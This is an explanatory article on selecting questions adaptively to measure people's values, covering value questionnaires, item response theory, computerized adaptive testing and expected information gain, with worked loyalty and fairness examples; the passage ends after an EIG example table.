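# Adaptive question selection for measuring people's values: computerized adaptive testing and expected information gain

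## What an adaptive values interview is

An adaptive values interview estimates how much a person cares about certain values, such as fairness or loyalty, using each answer to help choose the next question. An ordinary questionnaire asks everyone the same questions. The interviewer may be a person, a survey program or a language model. Suppose an AI interviewer has a few minutes to estimate how much weight a respondent gives to care, fairness and loyalty. If she has just explained that she would lie in court for her brother, asking whether family matters to her would add little information. An adaptive interviewer would instead ask a question whose answer is harder to predict from what she has already said.

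### Long questionnaires and short forms

The best-known value questionnaires come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. His theory divides human values into ten kinds, including benevolence, tradition and power, or into nineteen in a finer version. Most of the questionnaires consist of short portraits. For example, a respondent reads that a woman thinks it is important never to annoy anyone, then rates how much that woman is like her. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) lists each questionnaire's length, the time that 90% of respondents need, and its average reliability, which rises toward 1 as the items for a single value agree better with one another.

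| Questionnaire | Items | Time | Average reliability, ten values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz Value Survey | 57 | 10–20 minutes | 0.61 |
| Portrait Values Questionnaire, revised | 57 | 4–8 minutes | 0.77 |
| Portrait Values Questionnaire, 40 items | 40 | 4–8 minutes | 0.64 |
| Portrait Values Questionnaire, 21 items | 21 | 2–5 minutes | 0.57 |

The main alternative is the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which uses 30 items to measure five foundations of moral judgment: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Graham, Nosek and colleagues developed it in *Mapping the Moral Domain* (2011) because they thought existing value inventories missed part of morality.

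None of these is very long, but researchers seldom field one by itself. Duke University's Measuring Morality project put more than a dozen scales into one national survey of American adults, and typically had to shorten them to do so. Survey firms also charge by the question, and respondents tire. In a 2009 web experiment, Galešić and Bošnjak told people that a questionnaire would take 10, 20 or 30 minutes and shuffled the order of its blocks. The longer the announced time, the fewer people started and finished, and answers to later questions were faster, shorter and more uniform. Uniform answers are especially unhelpful for measuring values, because someone who gives every value the same rating reveals nothing about her priorities. *Exhaustive or Exhausting?* reports that in household interviews lasting two to three hours, an extra hour raised the probability of a skipped question by 10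 to 64%.

It is less clear how much a shorter survey helps. *Surely Shorter is Better?* (Hanson, Aizpurua and colleagues, 2025) compared 50-minute and 35-minute versions of the European Social Survey in Austria and found that the shorter one raised the response rate only slightly. Saving two minutes on a values questionnaire probably does not change whether someone takes part. The stronger reason for adaptive questioning is that researchers already ask fewer questions than they would like, and the usual way of shortening a questionnaire has a flaw.

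That usual method produces a fixed short form. Montgomery and Rossiter's *Adaptive Inventories* describes how researchers give a large set of items to a pilot sample, evaluate the items on those data, and keep one subset for everybody. Gosling's *Two Short Measures of Values (TIVI and TwIVI)* presents two such forms of the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire, one with 20 items and one with 10 (one per value). Both reproduce the full questionnaire's correlations with other measures. That is good enough for many studies of groups, but it doesn't show that a single item measures an individual well.

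Short forms are least accurate for people with unusual positions. Montgomery and Cutler explain why in *Computerized Adaptive Testing for Public Opinion Surveys* (2013): most respondents are near the middle of any scale, so the subset of items with the smallest total error consists of items that work well in the middle. A loyalty scale built this way will place a fierce loyalist at the top but give little idea of how far up she belongs. Their simulation shows the same problem for a less extreme person, whose true position is −1 on a scale where the average is 0 and most people fall between −2 and 2. Five fixed items placed her at −0.53, and five adaptive items placed her at −0.89. Two of the fixed items were so far from her position that her answers were predictable, so only three were useful. The simulated answers followed the statistical model exactly, and real answers will fit it less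 neatly.

Something similar happens with real answers, though. In *So many questions, so little time*, Montgomery and Rossiter studied a five-item version of a 30-item scale of right-wing authoritarianism, an attitude that combines deference to authority with hostility to dissenters. The short version measured people at the low end of the scale poorly, and this error made authoritarianism look like a stronger predictor of other political attitudes than it did on the full scale.

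### General values and concrete verdicts

"How much she weighs loyalty" can mean how important loyalty is to her in general or how much it influences her judgments of particular cases. Schwartz's questionnaires are designed to measure broad values that hold across situations, so their items leave out context. Schwartz grants that a person's priorities in a given situation may vary around these general ones. Other researchers collect judgments on particular cases, such as the trolley dilemma in the Duke survey, and infer what a person cares about from the pattern of answers.

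People's judgments of concrete acts do not always match the abstract principles they endorse. In *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations*, Blumenau and Lauderdale (2025) showed British and American respondents pairs of short vignettes and asked which act was more wrongful. One pair compared a man who lied about how many days he had taken off work with a man who left his dog out in the rain as a punishment. In a second experiment, Americans compared abstract statements from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire in pairs. They ranked care and fairness above sanctity, whereas respondents comparing concrete acts judged violations of sanctity (mostly degrading but harmless behaviour) about as bad as violations of care and fairness. Liberals and conservatives also ranked the concrete acts much more similarly than the abstract principles.

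Part of this may be due to the choice of vignettes. Blumenau and Lauderdale point out that their sanctity vignettes may have been more severe than the others, and that nobody can define the full set of possible violations to sample from fairly. But the foundation behind a vignette accounted for only 31% of the differences in severity among American respondents, and the rest came from the particulars of each case. An interviewer that has accurately measured a respondent's general regard for loyalty may therefore still predict her verdicts poorly. Which questions are worth asking depends on whether it is trying to learn that regard or her verdicts on particular cases.

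### One interview, step by step

An interviewer can't observe a person's loyalty directly and has to infer it from their answers, so statisticians call it a latent value and write it as θ. An item is one question or statement with its answer options, and the item bank is the set of items the interviewer chooses from.

Suppose, for simplicity, that loyalty has three levels. Before asking anything, the AI interviewer assigns a probability of 25% to low, 50% to middle and 25% to high. This distribution, called the prior, could come from a population survey or a guess. The first item reads: "A man reports his brother's tax fraud to the police. Was that wrong?" The interviewer needs a response model, a formula for the probability of each answer given the latent value and the item. Say that 20% of people with low loyalty would call the man's act wrong, compared with 50% of those in the middle and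 80% of those with high loyalty.

The respondent calls it wrong. The interviewer multiplies each prior probability by the matching answer probability and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The outcome is the posterior: 10% low, 50% middle, 40% high. In the notation of Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, with y for the answer and ξ for the question asked, the rule is

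p(θ | y, ξ) ∝ p(θ) × p(y | θ, ξ).

Two items remain in the bank. One is about a man who sells a friend's secrets for money, which 95%, 97% and 99% of the three groups would call wrong. The other is about a woman who refuses to give her sister a false alibi, which 10%, 30% and 80% would call wrong. The interviewer calculates beforehand how each possible answer would change the probabilities. Answering "wrong" to the alibi item would raise the chance of high loyalty from 40% to 67%, and "not wrong" would lower it to 15%. The respondent would almost certainly answer "wrong" to the item about secrets, which would move none of the three probabilities by more than a percentage point. So the interviewer asks about the alibi, updates the probabilities again, and checks whether to continue.

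Every method of adaptive questioning repeats the same loop: score the candidate items using the current belief about the latent value, ask the best one, update the belief, and decide whether to stop. The methods differ in how they model answers, score items, and decide when to stop. Item response theory, for example, replaces the three levels with a continuous scale and the invented percentages with curves that researchers fit to data. Montgomery and Cutler stop after a set number of items because time is the main constraint on surveys. The alternative is to continue until the estimate reaches a chosen precision. This requires more questions for some people than others but measures everyone about equally well.

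The loop can be simple. Pollsters have long asked self-described Democrats whether they are strong Democrats and skipped the matching question about Republicans. Adaptive selection extends this branching to question banks too large to plan by hand. The selections can also be computed before the interview. For a four-item scale in a 2016 pilot of the American National Election Study, Montgomery and Rossiter computed every path in advance and gave the polling firm a lookup table of 259 rows.

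Measuring three values is harder than measuring one. The interviewer can run a separate loop for each value, as methods that assume a single dimension require, or hold one joint belief about all three. A joint belief matters for items like the one about the brother's fraud, where "wrong" could come from strong loyalty or from weak concern for fairness. People also differ in how freely they give high ratings. Gosling recommends correcting for a respondent's average rating across all items, since priorities among values are what relate to behaviour. This correction is simple when everyone answers the same items. In an adaptive interview, the average depends partly on which items the interviewer chose, so the correction has to be built into the response model.

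### Two lineages

The loop has two independent origins. One is educational testing, where computerized adaptive testing grew out of item response theory in the late 1970s. The idea was to imitate a sensible examiner, who asks an easier question after one that proved too hard. The Graduate Record Examinations, a test for admission to American graduate schools, worked roughly this way until 2011. The other origin is Bayesian statistics. In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, Lindley (1956) used Claude Shannon's mathematics of communication to measure how much someone with a given prior learns from an experiment. The measure was meant for research that aims to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision. *Optimal experimental design* (2024), a review of the field, traces the criterion now called expected information gain to that paper. The two approaches have partly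 merged in practice, and the free survey software that Montgomery and Rossiter wrote offers selection rules from both.

### Choosing a question and composing one

The interviewer described so far chooses among items that someone wrote and tested beforehand, which takes considerable work. For their scale of political knowledge, Montgomery and Cutler assembled 70 questions, tested them on 810 people, and dropped six that performed badly.

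A language model can also compose new questions during the interview. If a respondent says she would report her brother only if his fraud had hurt somebody, a good interviewer will want to pursue that, and a question bank is unlikely to contain the right follow-up. But there are no data on how people with strong or weak loyalty answer a new question. Rainforth and colleagues note that scoring a question requires, at minimum, a way to simulate latent values and answers together. A language model can provide this simulation, but it is effectively a guess about who would say what. If the guess is wrong, the updated estimate of the respondent's values will be wrong too, and the scores of respondents who got different improvised questions won't be comparable. Composing questions is a separate ability from choosing them well. A chatbot can improvise follow-ups without calculating what any of them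 would reveal, and a testing program can make that calculation using only existing questions.

### Four designs to compare

Whether adaptive selection is worth the effort depends on what it replaces. Researchers compare it with three alternatives: the full battery, in which everyone answers every item; a fixed short form, in which everyone answers the same smaller set; and random selection, in which each respondent gets their own random draw from the item bank.

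Montgomery and Rossiter's procedure shows how the four fit together. They took recorded answers from people who had completed entire personality inventories and treated each person's score on the full battery as her true position. Then they calculated her score using only her answers to the items each shorter design would have picked. Later they ran a live experiment that randomly assigned respondents to take the fixed or the adaptive version first, then had everyone answer the remaining items. The live experiment is the more demanding test, because replaying old answers cannot show whether the order of questions affects what people say.

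Random questions are a useful check on short forms. Any item from a sound battery gives some information, so a short form should at least beat a random draw of the same length, but some do not. A published five-item form of a Machiavellianism scale had 15% more error than random items, and a 15-item form of an empathy scale had nearly 54% more. So when an adaptive design greatly outperforms a fixed form, the reason may simply be that the fixed form was poor.

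Agreement with the full battery is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks. When the item bank is small, any subset will agree fairly well with the whole, however the items are chosen. Agreement also shows only that the short interview reproduces the questionnaire's score. If the questionnaire misses how the respondent would judge her brother's case, a short interview that reproduces its score will miss it too.

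## Item response theory and computerized adaptive testing

Item response theory (IRT) replaces the invented percentages in the tax fraud example with a curve for each item. Computerized adaptive testing (CAT) uses those curves to choose the next item.

### The two-parameter model

For an item with two possible answers, the usual curve is

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

The latent value θ is the respondent's loyalty. Researchers usually set the scale so that the average person is at 0 and about two thirds of people are between −1 and 1.

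The location b is the point on the scale where half of the people at that point say yes. School testers call it difficulty, because pupils need more ability to have an even chance of correctly answering an item with a higher b. For a moral statement, b measures how demanding or extreme the statement is. "Friends should help each other move house" would have a low b, since even people who care little about loyalty would agree. "A person should lie in court to keep a brother out of prison" would have a high b.

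The discrimination a is the steepness of the curve. Suppose that the statement "It is wrong to report a brother's tax fraud to the police" has a = 1.5 and b = 0. Then 18% of people at −1, 50% of people at 0 and 82% of people at 1 agree with it. With a = 0.8, the figures would be 31%, 50% and 69%, and an answer would give much less information about a person's position. Discrimination is low when answers depend heavily on something other than the value being measured. For example, whether someone thinks people who move away should keep supporting their home town's football team depends partly on loyalty, but also heavily on their attitude to football.

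The interviewer combines several answers by multiplying their probabilities. This is valid only if, among equally loyal people, knowing the answer to one item doesn't help predict the answer to another. Three questions about the same brother would probably violate this assumption. A respondent who has fallen out with her own brother might answer all three the same way, and the interviewer would count one piece of evidence three times.

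### Agree-disagree scales

Most values questionnaires offer a range of answers rather than yes and no. Montgomery and Rossiter handle these with the graded response model, which dates from 1969. Each item still has one discrimination, but there is now a separate location for each step up the answer scale:

P(answer k or higher) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − bₖ))).

Subtracting the probability of answering k + 1 or higher gives the probability of answering exactly k.

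Suppose the tax fraud statement has four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with a = 1.5 and steps at −1.5, 0 and 1.5. About 40% of people with average loyalty would choose "disagree", another 40% would choose "agree", and about 10% would choose each extreme. At a loyalty of 1.5, half would choose "strongly agree" and another 40% would choose "agree". The extra options are most useful for people far from the middle, because a yes-or-no version would show that people at 1.5 nearly always agree, but not how strongly.

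### Calibrating the item bank

Before running any adaptive interviews, researchers give the items to a calibration sample and estimate each item's parameters. The share of people who agree with a statement largely determines its location. Its discrimination depends on how much more often people who score high on the other items agree with it than people who score low. A program estimates all the parameters together by finding the values that make the recorded answers most probable.

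The answers alone don't determine the zero point or the unit of the θ scale. Researchers therefore assume that θ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the calibration sample, so a score of +1 means one standard deviation above that sample's average. Montgomery and Cutler recruited their 810 calibration respondents on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Its workers know more about politics than the American public does, so Montgomery and Cutler warn against using their item estimates for other populations. The same problem would arise for a bank of loyalty questions calibrated on students.

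During the interview, the program treats the estimated item parameters as exact. A rule that favours high discrimination will tend to pick items whose discrimination happened to be overestimated in the calibration sample. The interview will then appear somewhat more precise than it is, especially if that sample was small.

### Item information and the standard error

An answer is informative if it would be much more likely at some levels of loyalty than at nearby ones. To make this exact, let y be 1 for yes and 0 for no. The logarithm of the probability of the answer is

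y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P).

As θ increases, P changes at the rate aP(1 − P), so the slope of this expression is a(y − P). At the respondent's true position the slope averages zero, because y is on average equal to P. What matters is how far from zero it typically is. Fisher information is the average of the squared slope. Since the variance of a yes-or-no answer is P(1 − P), this comes to

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P).

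P(1 − P) is largest, at 0.25, when yes and no are equally likely. An item is therefore most informative about people located at b, where its information is a²/4. This maximum grows with the square of the discrimination a, so an item with a = 1.5 provides up to 0.56 units of information, and an item with a = 0.8 provides up to 0.16.

The same calculation for the four-option statement gives 0.65 at θ = 0, slightly more than the 0.56 for its yes-or-no version. The difference is much larger at θ = 1.5, where the four-option version gives 0.61 and the yes-or-no version gives 0.19.

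Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. A standard normal prior (mean 0, standard deviation 1) contributes one unit. A standard error of 0.4 requires 6.25 units, so the answers must supply the other 5.25. That would take at least six items with a = 2, ten with a = 1.5, or 33 with a = 0.8, even if every item were located exactly at the respondent's position. In a short interview, highly discriminating items therefore matter at least as much as the method of choosing among them.

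### The adaptive cycle

A CAT program runs the same loop as before, now scoring each item by its information. Suppose the interviewer has a standard normal prior and a bank of three yes-or-no loyalty items:

- A (a = 1.5, b = 0): It is wrong to report a brother's tax fraud to the police.
- B (a = 2, b = 1.5): A person should lie in court to keep a brother out of prison.
- C (a = 0.8, b = 0): People who move away should keep supporting their home town's team.

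| Current estimate of θ | Information from A | from B | from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| +0.5 (after yes to A) | already asked | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| −0.5 (after no to A) | already asked | 0.07 | 0.15 |

The interviewer starts with A rather than B. B has the highest discrimination, but only 5% of people with average loyalty would say yes to it, so their answers are too predictable. If the respondent says yes to A, her estimate rises to about +0.5, which is close enough to B's location to make B the best next item. If she says no, her estimate falls to about −0.5, where almost nobody says yes to B, the perjury item, so the mediocre item C is a better choice.

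The first answer reduces the standard error from 1 to about 0.85. If she says yes to A and then yes to B, her estimate rises to 1.35 with a standard error of 0.71. If she says yes to A and then no to B, her estimate is 0.31 with a standard error of 0.74.

These estimates are posterior means, which Montgomery and Cutler also use. An estimate that ignored the prior would fail at this stage, because a yes to A becomes more probable the more loyal she is, so after that single answer the best-fitting θ is infinite.

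**Choosing by expected variance.** Fisher information is the traditional selection rule, but the calculation above evaluates it at a single point, as if the current estimate were correct. Early in an interview it may be far off. Montgomery and Cutler instead choose the item with the smallest expected posterior variance:

P(yes) × Var(θ | yes) + P(no) × Var(θ | no).

In the example, after a no to A, Fisher information is twice as high for C as for B, so the first rule selects C. The expected posterior variance is about 0.65 for both, so the second rule gives almost no reason to choose one over the other. Her standard error is still 0.85, so she could easily be more loyal than one answer suggests, in which case B would be a useful question. The choice of rule may matter for an interview about values, which is likely to be short. Montgomery and Cutler report that the common selection rules lead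 to similar results after about 30 items but can differ a good deal in short tests.

The prior affects the choice of items as well as the estimate. In Montgomery and Cutler's simulations, a prior with a standard deviation of 1 dominated item selection until the respondent had answered many questions, while a standard deviation of 10 led the program to ask extreme and uninformative items early on. They settled on about 1.3 for choosing items and 1 for the final score. An interviewer could also base the prior on what it already knows about a person. In Montgomery and Cutler's example, a test of political ideology starts by assuming that strong Democrats are more liberal than strong Republicans. This saves questions when the assumption is right, but if someone is atypical of her group, the estimate starts further from her true position.

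The standard-error rule ends the interview once the standard error falls below a target, such as 0.4. The target must be achievable with the items in the bank. With only A, B and C, the respondent who said yes to A would finish with a standard error of about 0.7 whatever she answered next, so the program would run out of items before reaching 0.4. A practical interview therefore also needs a maximum length. Montgomery and Rossiter's software can also stop when the remaining items would add too little information to be worth asking.

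Three yes-or-no items allow eight patterns of answers, but many of them hardly ever occur on a fixed form, because someone who would commit perjury for her brother will rarely object to a milder form of loyalty. In Montgomery and Cutler's simulation, where respondents always gave their more probable answer, three adaptive items sorted people into eight groups, compared with four for three fixed items.

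### Measuring several values at once

A school test usually has one ability to measure, and a correct answer always counts in its favour. A verdict on the brother's case depends on both loyalty and fairness, so multidimensional IRT gives the item a separate discrimination for each:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d))).

The constant d replaces the location. If θ₁ is loyalty and θ₂ is fairness, the tax fraud statement might have a₁ = 1.2 and a₂ = −1.2. A respondent who says yes then probably values loyalty more than fairness, but her answer doesn't show whether she cares a lot about both or little about either.

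More items of the same kind would measure that difference more precisely but still leave the overall level unknown. To measure each value, the interviewer needs an item that involves only one of them, such as whether she would turn down a better job to stay with colleagues who depend on her. A multidimensional program can look for such items by choosing the one that most reduces the total uncertainty about all the values. It can also use correlations among the values. If people who care about fairness also tend to care about suffering, an answer about one is weak evidence about the other, which may make a question unnecessary.

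### Forced choices between values

Asking people to choose between values shows their priorities more directly than correcting their ratings for each person's average. In *On the relative importance of personal values*, Grad, Mendes Teixeira and colleagues compared corrected ratings with a computerized test that asks which of two values matters more, using samples from Germany, Brazil, Spain and Israel.

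Response models can handle such choices. In the simplest version, each option has an attractiveness, which depends on how strongly the respondent holds the value behind it, and the chance of choosing option i over option j is

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uᵢ − uⱼ))),

where u is the attractiveness of an option. Pairing each of Schwartz's ten values with every other takes 45 comparisons. An adaptive interviewer could skip many of them. If the respondent has clearly put loyalty above fairness and fairness above wealth, there is little point in asking her to compare loyalty with wealth.

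The drawback is that choices reveal more about how a person ranks her values than about how strongly she holds them. Someone with strong moral convictions and someone with weak ones can rank care, fairness and loyalty identically. The ranking may be enough to learn how a person would resolve conflicts among the three, but it isn't enough to compare how much different people care about loyalty.

### Statements that are too mild

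In every yes-or-no and agree-disagree model so far, more loyalty means more agreement, but a very loyal person might disagree with a mild statement. Someone indifferent to family would reject "Family usually deserves the benefit of the doubt" as too strong, and someone who believes family comes first without exception might reject it as too weak. The assumption is more reasonable for arithmetic questions, because people who get better at arithmetic don't start getting easy sums wrong.

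Ideal-point models allow for both reasons. The probability of agreeing is highest when the statement matches the respondent's own position, and it falls as the distance grows in either direction. A widely used one is the generalized graded unfolding model. For a yes-or-no item, with x as the respondent's position minus the statement's, it is

P(agree) = (e^(α(x−τ)) + e^(α(2x−τ))) / (1 + e^(3αx) + e^(α(x−τ)) + e^(α(2x−τ))).

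The 1 in the denominator represents people who disagree from below, and e^(3αx) represents those who disagree from above. α is the discrimination, and τ controls how wide the range of agreement is. With α = 1.5 and τ = −1, 82% of people located exactly at the statement agree with it. On either side, this falls to 55% one unit away and 19% two units away.

This changes adaptive testing in two ways. First, a single "disagree" is now ambiguous, because the respondent could be well above or well below the statement. Second, a statement located exactly at the respondent's position is now the worst choice instead of the best, because the curve is flat at its peak. The interviewer learns more from statements somewhat to one side of that position.

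McMillan, in *Computerized Adaptive Testing for Ideal Point Personality Assessment*, tested how much trouble the ambiguity causes. McMillan took 1,724 online workers' answers to 111 items about conscientiousness and replayed them as if the workers had taken adaptive tests of 6 or 12 items. How the test began mattered most. Asking two or three items from across the whole range before adapting worked better than adapting from the first answer. Adaptive tests then estimated people's positions more accurately than fixed tests of the same length, but were no better at deciding which job applicants would pass a cut-off.

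The US Army and Navy have used adaptive personality tests that combine ideal-point models with forced choices. Whether a values interview needs an ideal-point model depends on its items. Few people would reject "It is wrong to betray a friend" for being too mild, but they seem more likely to reject carefully qualified statements, like those a language model might write, for that reason.

### What the moral questionnaires measure

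An interviewer who scores care, fairness and loyalty separately assumes that they are distinct dimensions. The evidence for this from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire is mixed, and loyalty is the most doubtful of the three.

Half of that questionnaire consists of relevance items, which ask how much a consideration, such as whether someone suffered emotionally, matters when deciding whether something is wrong. The other half asks for agreement with moral judgments. Forsberg and Sjöberg (2024), in *A Validation Study of the Extended Relevance Scale using the D3mirt Package*, fitted a multidimensional graded response model to the 15 relevance items and two new ones about harming or abandoning one's group. In each of two American samples, of 1,560 and 1,380 people, they found one dimension of compassion and another of conformity, which were almost unrelated.

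The items about groups did not belong clearly to either the conformity set or the compassion set. Those about betraying the group or showing a lack of loyalty were closer to conformity, while those about abandoning or hurting it were closer to compassion. All of them worked about equally well when added to either set. This is a practical problem for an adaptive interview, because if one respondent gets items about betrayal and another gets items about abandonment, their loyalty scores will measure slightly different things.

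Factor analysis is closely related to IRT, and an item's loading plays much the same role as its discrimination. Studies using factor analysis also find that loyalty splits into separate factors. Zakharin and Bates (2021) reviewed earlier attempts to fit the five foundations in *Remapping the foundations of morality* and found that none fitted well. In the questionnaire's original data, the five-factor model scored 0.824 on an index where researchers usually want at least 0.95. Their own model has seven foundations, with loyalty to one's clan separate from loyalty to one's country. It also includes a general factor, which may partly reflect a tendency to agree with everything. Adding factors makes it easier to fit any one dataset, but this model also fitted well in four further samples, including ones from Australia and China.

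Item format also matters. Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Morality*, analysed answers from 464,229 people and got a much better fit once their model accounted for the difference between relevance and judgment items. So two people's scores could differ partly because an adaptive program gave one of them more judgment items. The simplest precaution is to use only one format. Forsberg and Sjöberg had earlier found that the relevance items formed better scales, perhaps because the judgment items vary so much in length and complexity.

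A newer version of the questionnaire drops the two formats and divides fairness into equality and proportionality, the idea that people should get what they have earned. An IRT study examined the answers of 1,049 trainee teachers in Ghana to this version. Wild, Fobi and Möhring (2025), in *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation*, reanalysed the same data. They found support for the questionnaire's six foundations, but only weak support for grouping them into two broader orientations, one protecting individuals and the other holding groups together. So an interviewer who has asked about authority should probably still ask about loyalty.

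One moral test seems to have a single dimension. The Defining Issues Test presents six stories and asks respondents to rank considerations by importance, each of which represents a stage in Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development. *Stages of moral judgment development* reports an IRT analysis of 55,319 cases in which the order of the stages matched the theory well. That makes the test a natural candidate for ordinary adaptive testing, but it measures how developed someone's moral reasoning is, not whether they put loyalty above fairness.

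### Existing adaptive tests of values

Adaptive value scales already exist. Montgomery and Rossiter's free software package, catSurv, includes item parameters for four sets of items from the Schwartz Value Survey and for scales of right-wing authoritarianism, support for social hierarchy, and various personality traits. In the Schwartz items, the respondent sees a value with a short explanation, such as "LOYAL (faithful to my friends, group)", and rates it from −1 if she opposes it to 7 if it is of supreme importance. The graded response model treats these ratings as nine ordered answers.

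The documentation for the four banks is in catSurv's *Self-Transcendence (Schwartz Values) Cat Object*, *Conservation (Schwartz Values) Cat Object*, *Openness to Change (Schwartz Values) Cat Object* and *Self-Enhancement (Schwartz Values) Cat Object*.

| Item bank | Items | Calibration respondents | Prior mean | Prior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | 13 | 9,133 | 0.004 | 1.2 |
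| Conservation | 14 | 8,891 | 0.480 | 1.4 |
| Openness to change | 11 | 9,166 | −3.54 | 1.2 |
| Self-enhancement | 11 | 9,215 | −0.09 | 1.2 |

More than 90% of each calibration sample came from myPersonality, an online project that did not sample the population systematically. The other 718 respondents came from a 2018 YouGov survey, which matched them to a sampling frame by gender, age, race and education. The prior means come from the YouGov respondents. The prior mean for openness to change is so far from the others that it may have a misplaced decimal point, so it is worth checking before using that bank. The item "reciprocation of favors" also appears in both the openness and conservation banks, which is odd because Schwartz's theory treats the two values as opposites.

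These banks have a more basic limitation for the interview about care, fairness and loyalty. The self-transcendence bank puts "loyal", "equality", "social justice" and "helpful" on one scale, so a respondent devoted to her friends but indifferent to equality could get the same score as someone with the reverse priorities. The bank measures a general concern for other people and nature, which may be what a political scientist wants, but it can't show how a respondent trades these values off against each other.

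Montgomery and Rossiter's *Computerized Adaptive Testing for Survey Research* lists four response models that the software package supports. All four assume one dimension, and none is an ideal-point model. To score the three values separately, a researcher would have to write and calibrate an item bank for each, or build a multidimensional test with other tools.

### When an item works differently across groups

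Respondents in an adaptive interview answer different questions, and their scores are comparable only because the item curves put everyone on the same scale. This requires each item to have the same curve for everyone. If equally loyal people from two cultures have different chances of agreeing with a statement meant to measure loyalty, psychometricians call this differential item functioning.

Suppose the tax fraud statement has b = 0 in English but b = 1 in a translation, because the translated verb sounds less like informing on someone. Among people of average loyalty, 50% of English speakers would agree with the statement, but only 18% of speakers of the other language would. After a "no" from one of the latter, an interviewer using the English curve would lower its loyalty estimate to about −0.5, when the correct curve would lower it only to about −0.3. It would then choose a next item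 suited to someone less loyal than the respondent. One faulty item has less effect in a questionnaire with dozens of items than in a five-item interview, where it makes up a fifth of the evidence.

Such differences can arise even within one country and language. In *Rethinking Measuring Moral Foundations in Prisoners*, Han and Paruzel-Czachura compared how 382 Polish prisoners and 382 other Poles answered the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. For each foundation, at least one item worked differently in the two groups. They then used alignment, a statistical method that estimates group averages while allowing some item parameters to differ. After this correction, prisoners still scored lower on care and fairness and higher on loyalty, authority and purity, so the biased items had not produced the overall pattern. The loyalty result is less certain than the others because that scale missed one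 of their criteria for a successful alignment (92% against a required 95%).

Comparisons between countries depend on which parameters differ. If an item's discrimination is the same everywhere but its location isn't, researchers can still study how loyalty relates to other attitudes within each country, but they can't safely compare the countries' averages, because a difference could come from the items. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* describes this situation for the 21-item version of Schwartz's portrait questionnaire in the European Social Survey. Researchers could distinguish only seven values rather than ten, and even for those, the parameters equivalent to location differed across countries.

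The longer, revised questionnaire is more reliable. In *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) tested 32 language versions of it on 53,472 people, and it measured 15 of its 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups. But scores that are reliable within each group may still not be comparable between groups, because a consistent bias in one group's scores doesn't make them less reliable.

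The usual remedy is to calibrate the item bank in every group the interviewer will meet. Items that work the same way in every group keep a single set of parameters, which places the groups on a common scale. Researchers give the other items separate parameters for each group or remove them from the bank. This only works if enough items can share parameters across groups and the researchers know in advance which groups to compare.

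## Expected information gain as the selection rule

Before asking a question, the interviewer can calculate the question's expected information gain (EIG), which is how much the answer would reduce the interviewer's uncertainty on average. EIG takes into account every position on the scale that the interviewer still considers possible, whereas Fisher information describes how well an item separates people near one point.

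### Entropy

The measure of uncertainty is Shannon's entropy. If the interviewer gives each possible state of θ a probability p(θ), its entropy is

H(θ) = −Σ p(θ) log₂ p(θ),

in units called bits. An interviewer that gives even odds to two possibilities has 1 bit of uncertainty, the same as for a coin toss. At 82% to 18% it has 0.68 bits, and when it is certain it has none.

On a continuous scale, an integral replaces the sum, and only differences in entropy have a clear meaning. If the posterior is roughly normal, halving the standard error reduces entropy by one bit. Reducing the standard error from 1 to the earlier target of 0.4 therefore takes log₂(2.5), or 1.32 bits. Reaching that target takes at least ten yes-or-no items with a discrimination of 1.5, so even ideally placed items of this kind provide only about 0.13 bits each. A yes-or-no answer could in principle provide one bit, but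 answers about values provide much less because people with the same values often answer differently.

### Two formulas for the same quantity

The first formula follows the definition. For a question ξ with possible answers y,

EIG(ξ) = H(θ) − Σ p(y | ξ) H(θ | y, ξ).

The interviewer works out what it would believe after each possible answer, takes the entropy of each of those beliefs, and averages them using the predicted probabilities of the answers. The second formula uses the entropy of the answer:

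EIG(ξ) = H(y | ξ) − Σ p(θ) H(y | θ, ξ).

The first term is the interviewer's current uncertainty about the respondent's answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if the interviewer knew her values. The difference is the uncertainty that comes from not knowing her values, which is the only part that makes the question worth asking.

The two are equal because of Bayes' rule, which implies that

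p(θ | y, ξ) / p(θ) = p(y | θ, ξ) / p(y | ξ).

We take the logarithm of both sides and average over all pairs of values and answers, weighted by their probability. On the left, −log p(θ) averages to H(θ), and log p(θ | y, ξ) averages to minus the expected entropy after the answer, which gives the first formula. The same step on the right gives the second formula. Statisticians call this quantity the mutual information between θ and y.

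The second formula is usually easier to compute, as Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues pointed out in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011). With 50 candidate questions and four answer options each, the first formula requires 200 hypothetical posteriors, while the second needs only the current one. A program can draw, say, 1,000 combinations of care, fairness and loyalty from the current posterior. For each question, it calculates the answer probabilities under each combination, averages them, takes the entropy of the average, and subtracts the average of the 1,000 separate entropies. This works because the program can list every possible answer. Free-text answers are much harder, and Rainforth and colleagues describe the extra layer of simulation they require.

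### A worked example

Suppose a respondent puts either fairness or loyalty first, and the interviewer gives each possibility even odds. It can ask one of these questions:

1. Was a manager right to promote a stranger over a slightly less qualified friend?
2. Is it wrong to eat meat?
3. Is it wrong to steal from a blind man?

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of yes if fairness comes first | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
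| Chance of yes if loyalty comes first | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Entropy of the predicted answer | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.194 |
| Average entropy once θ is known | 0.595 | 1.000 | 0.192 |
| EIG in bits | 0.397 | 0 | 0.003 |

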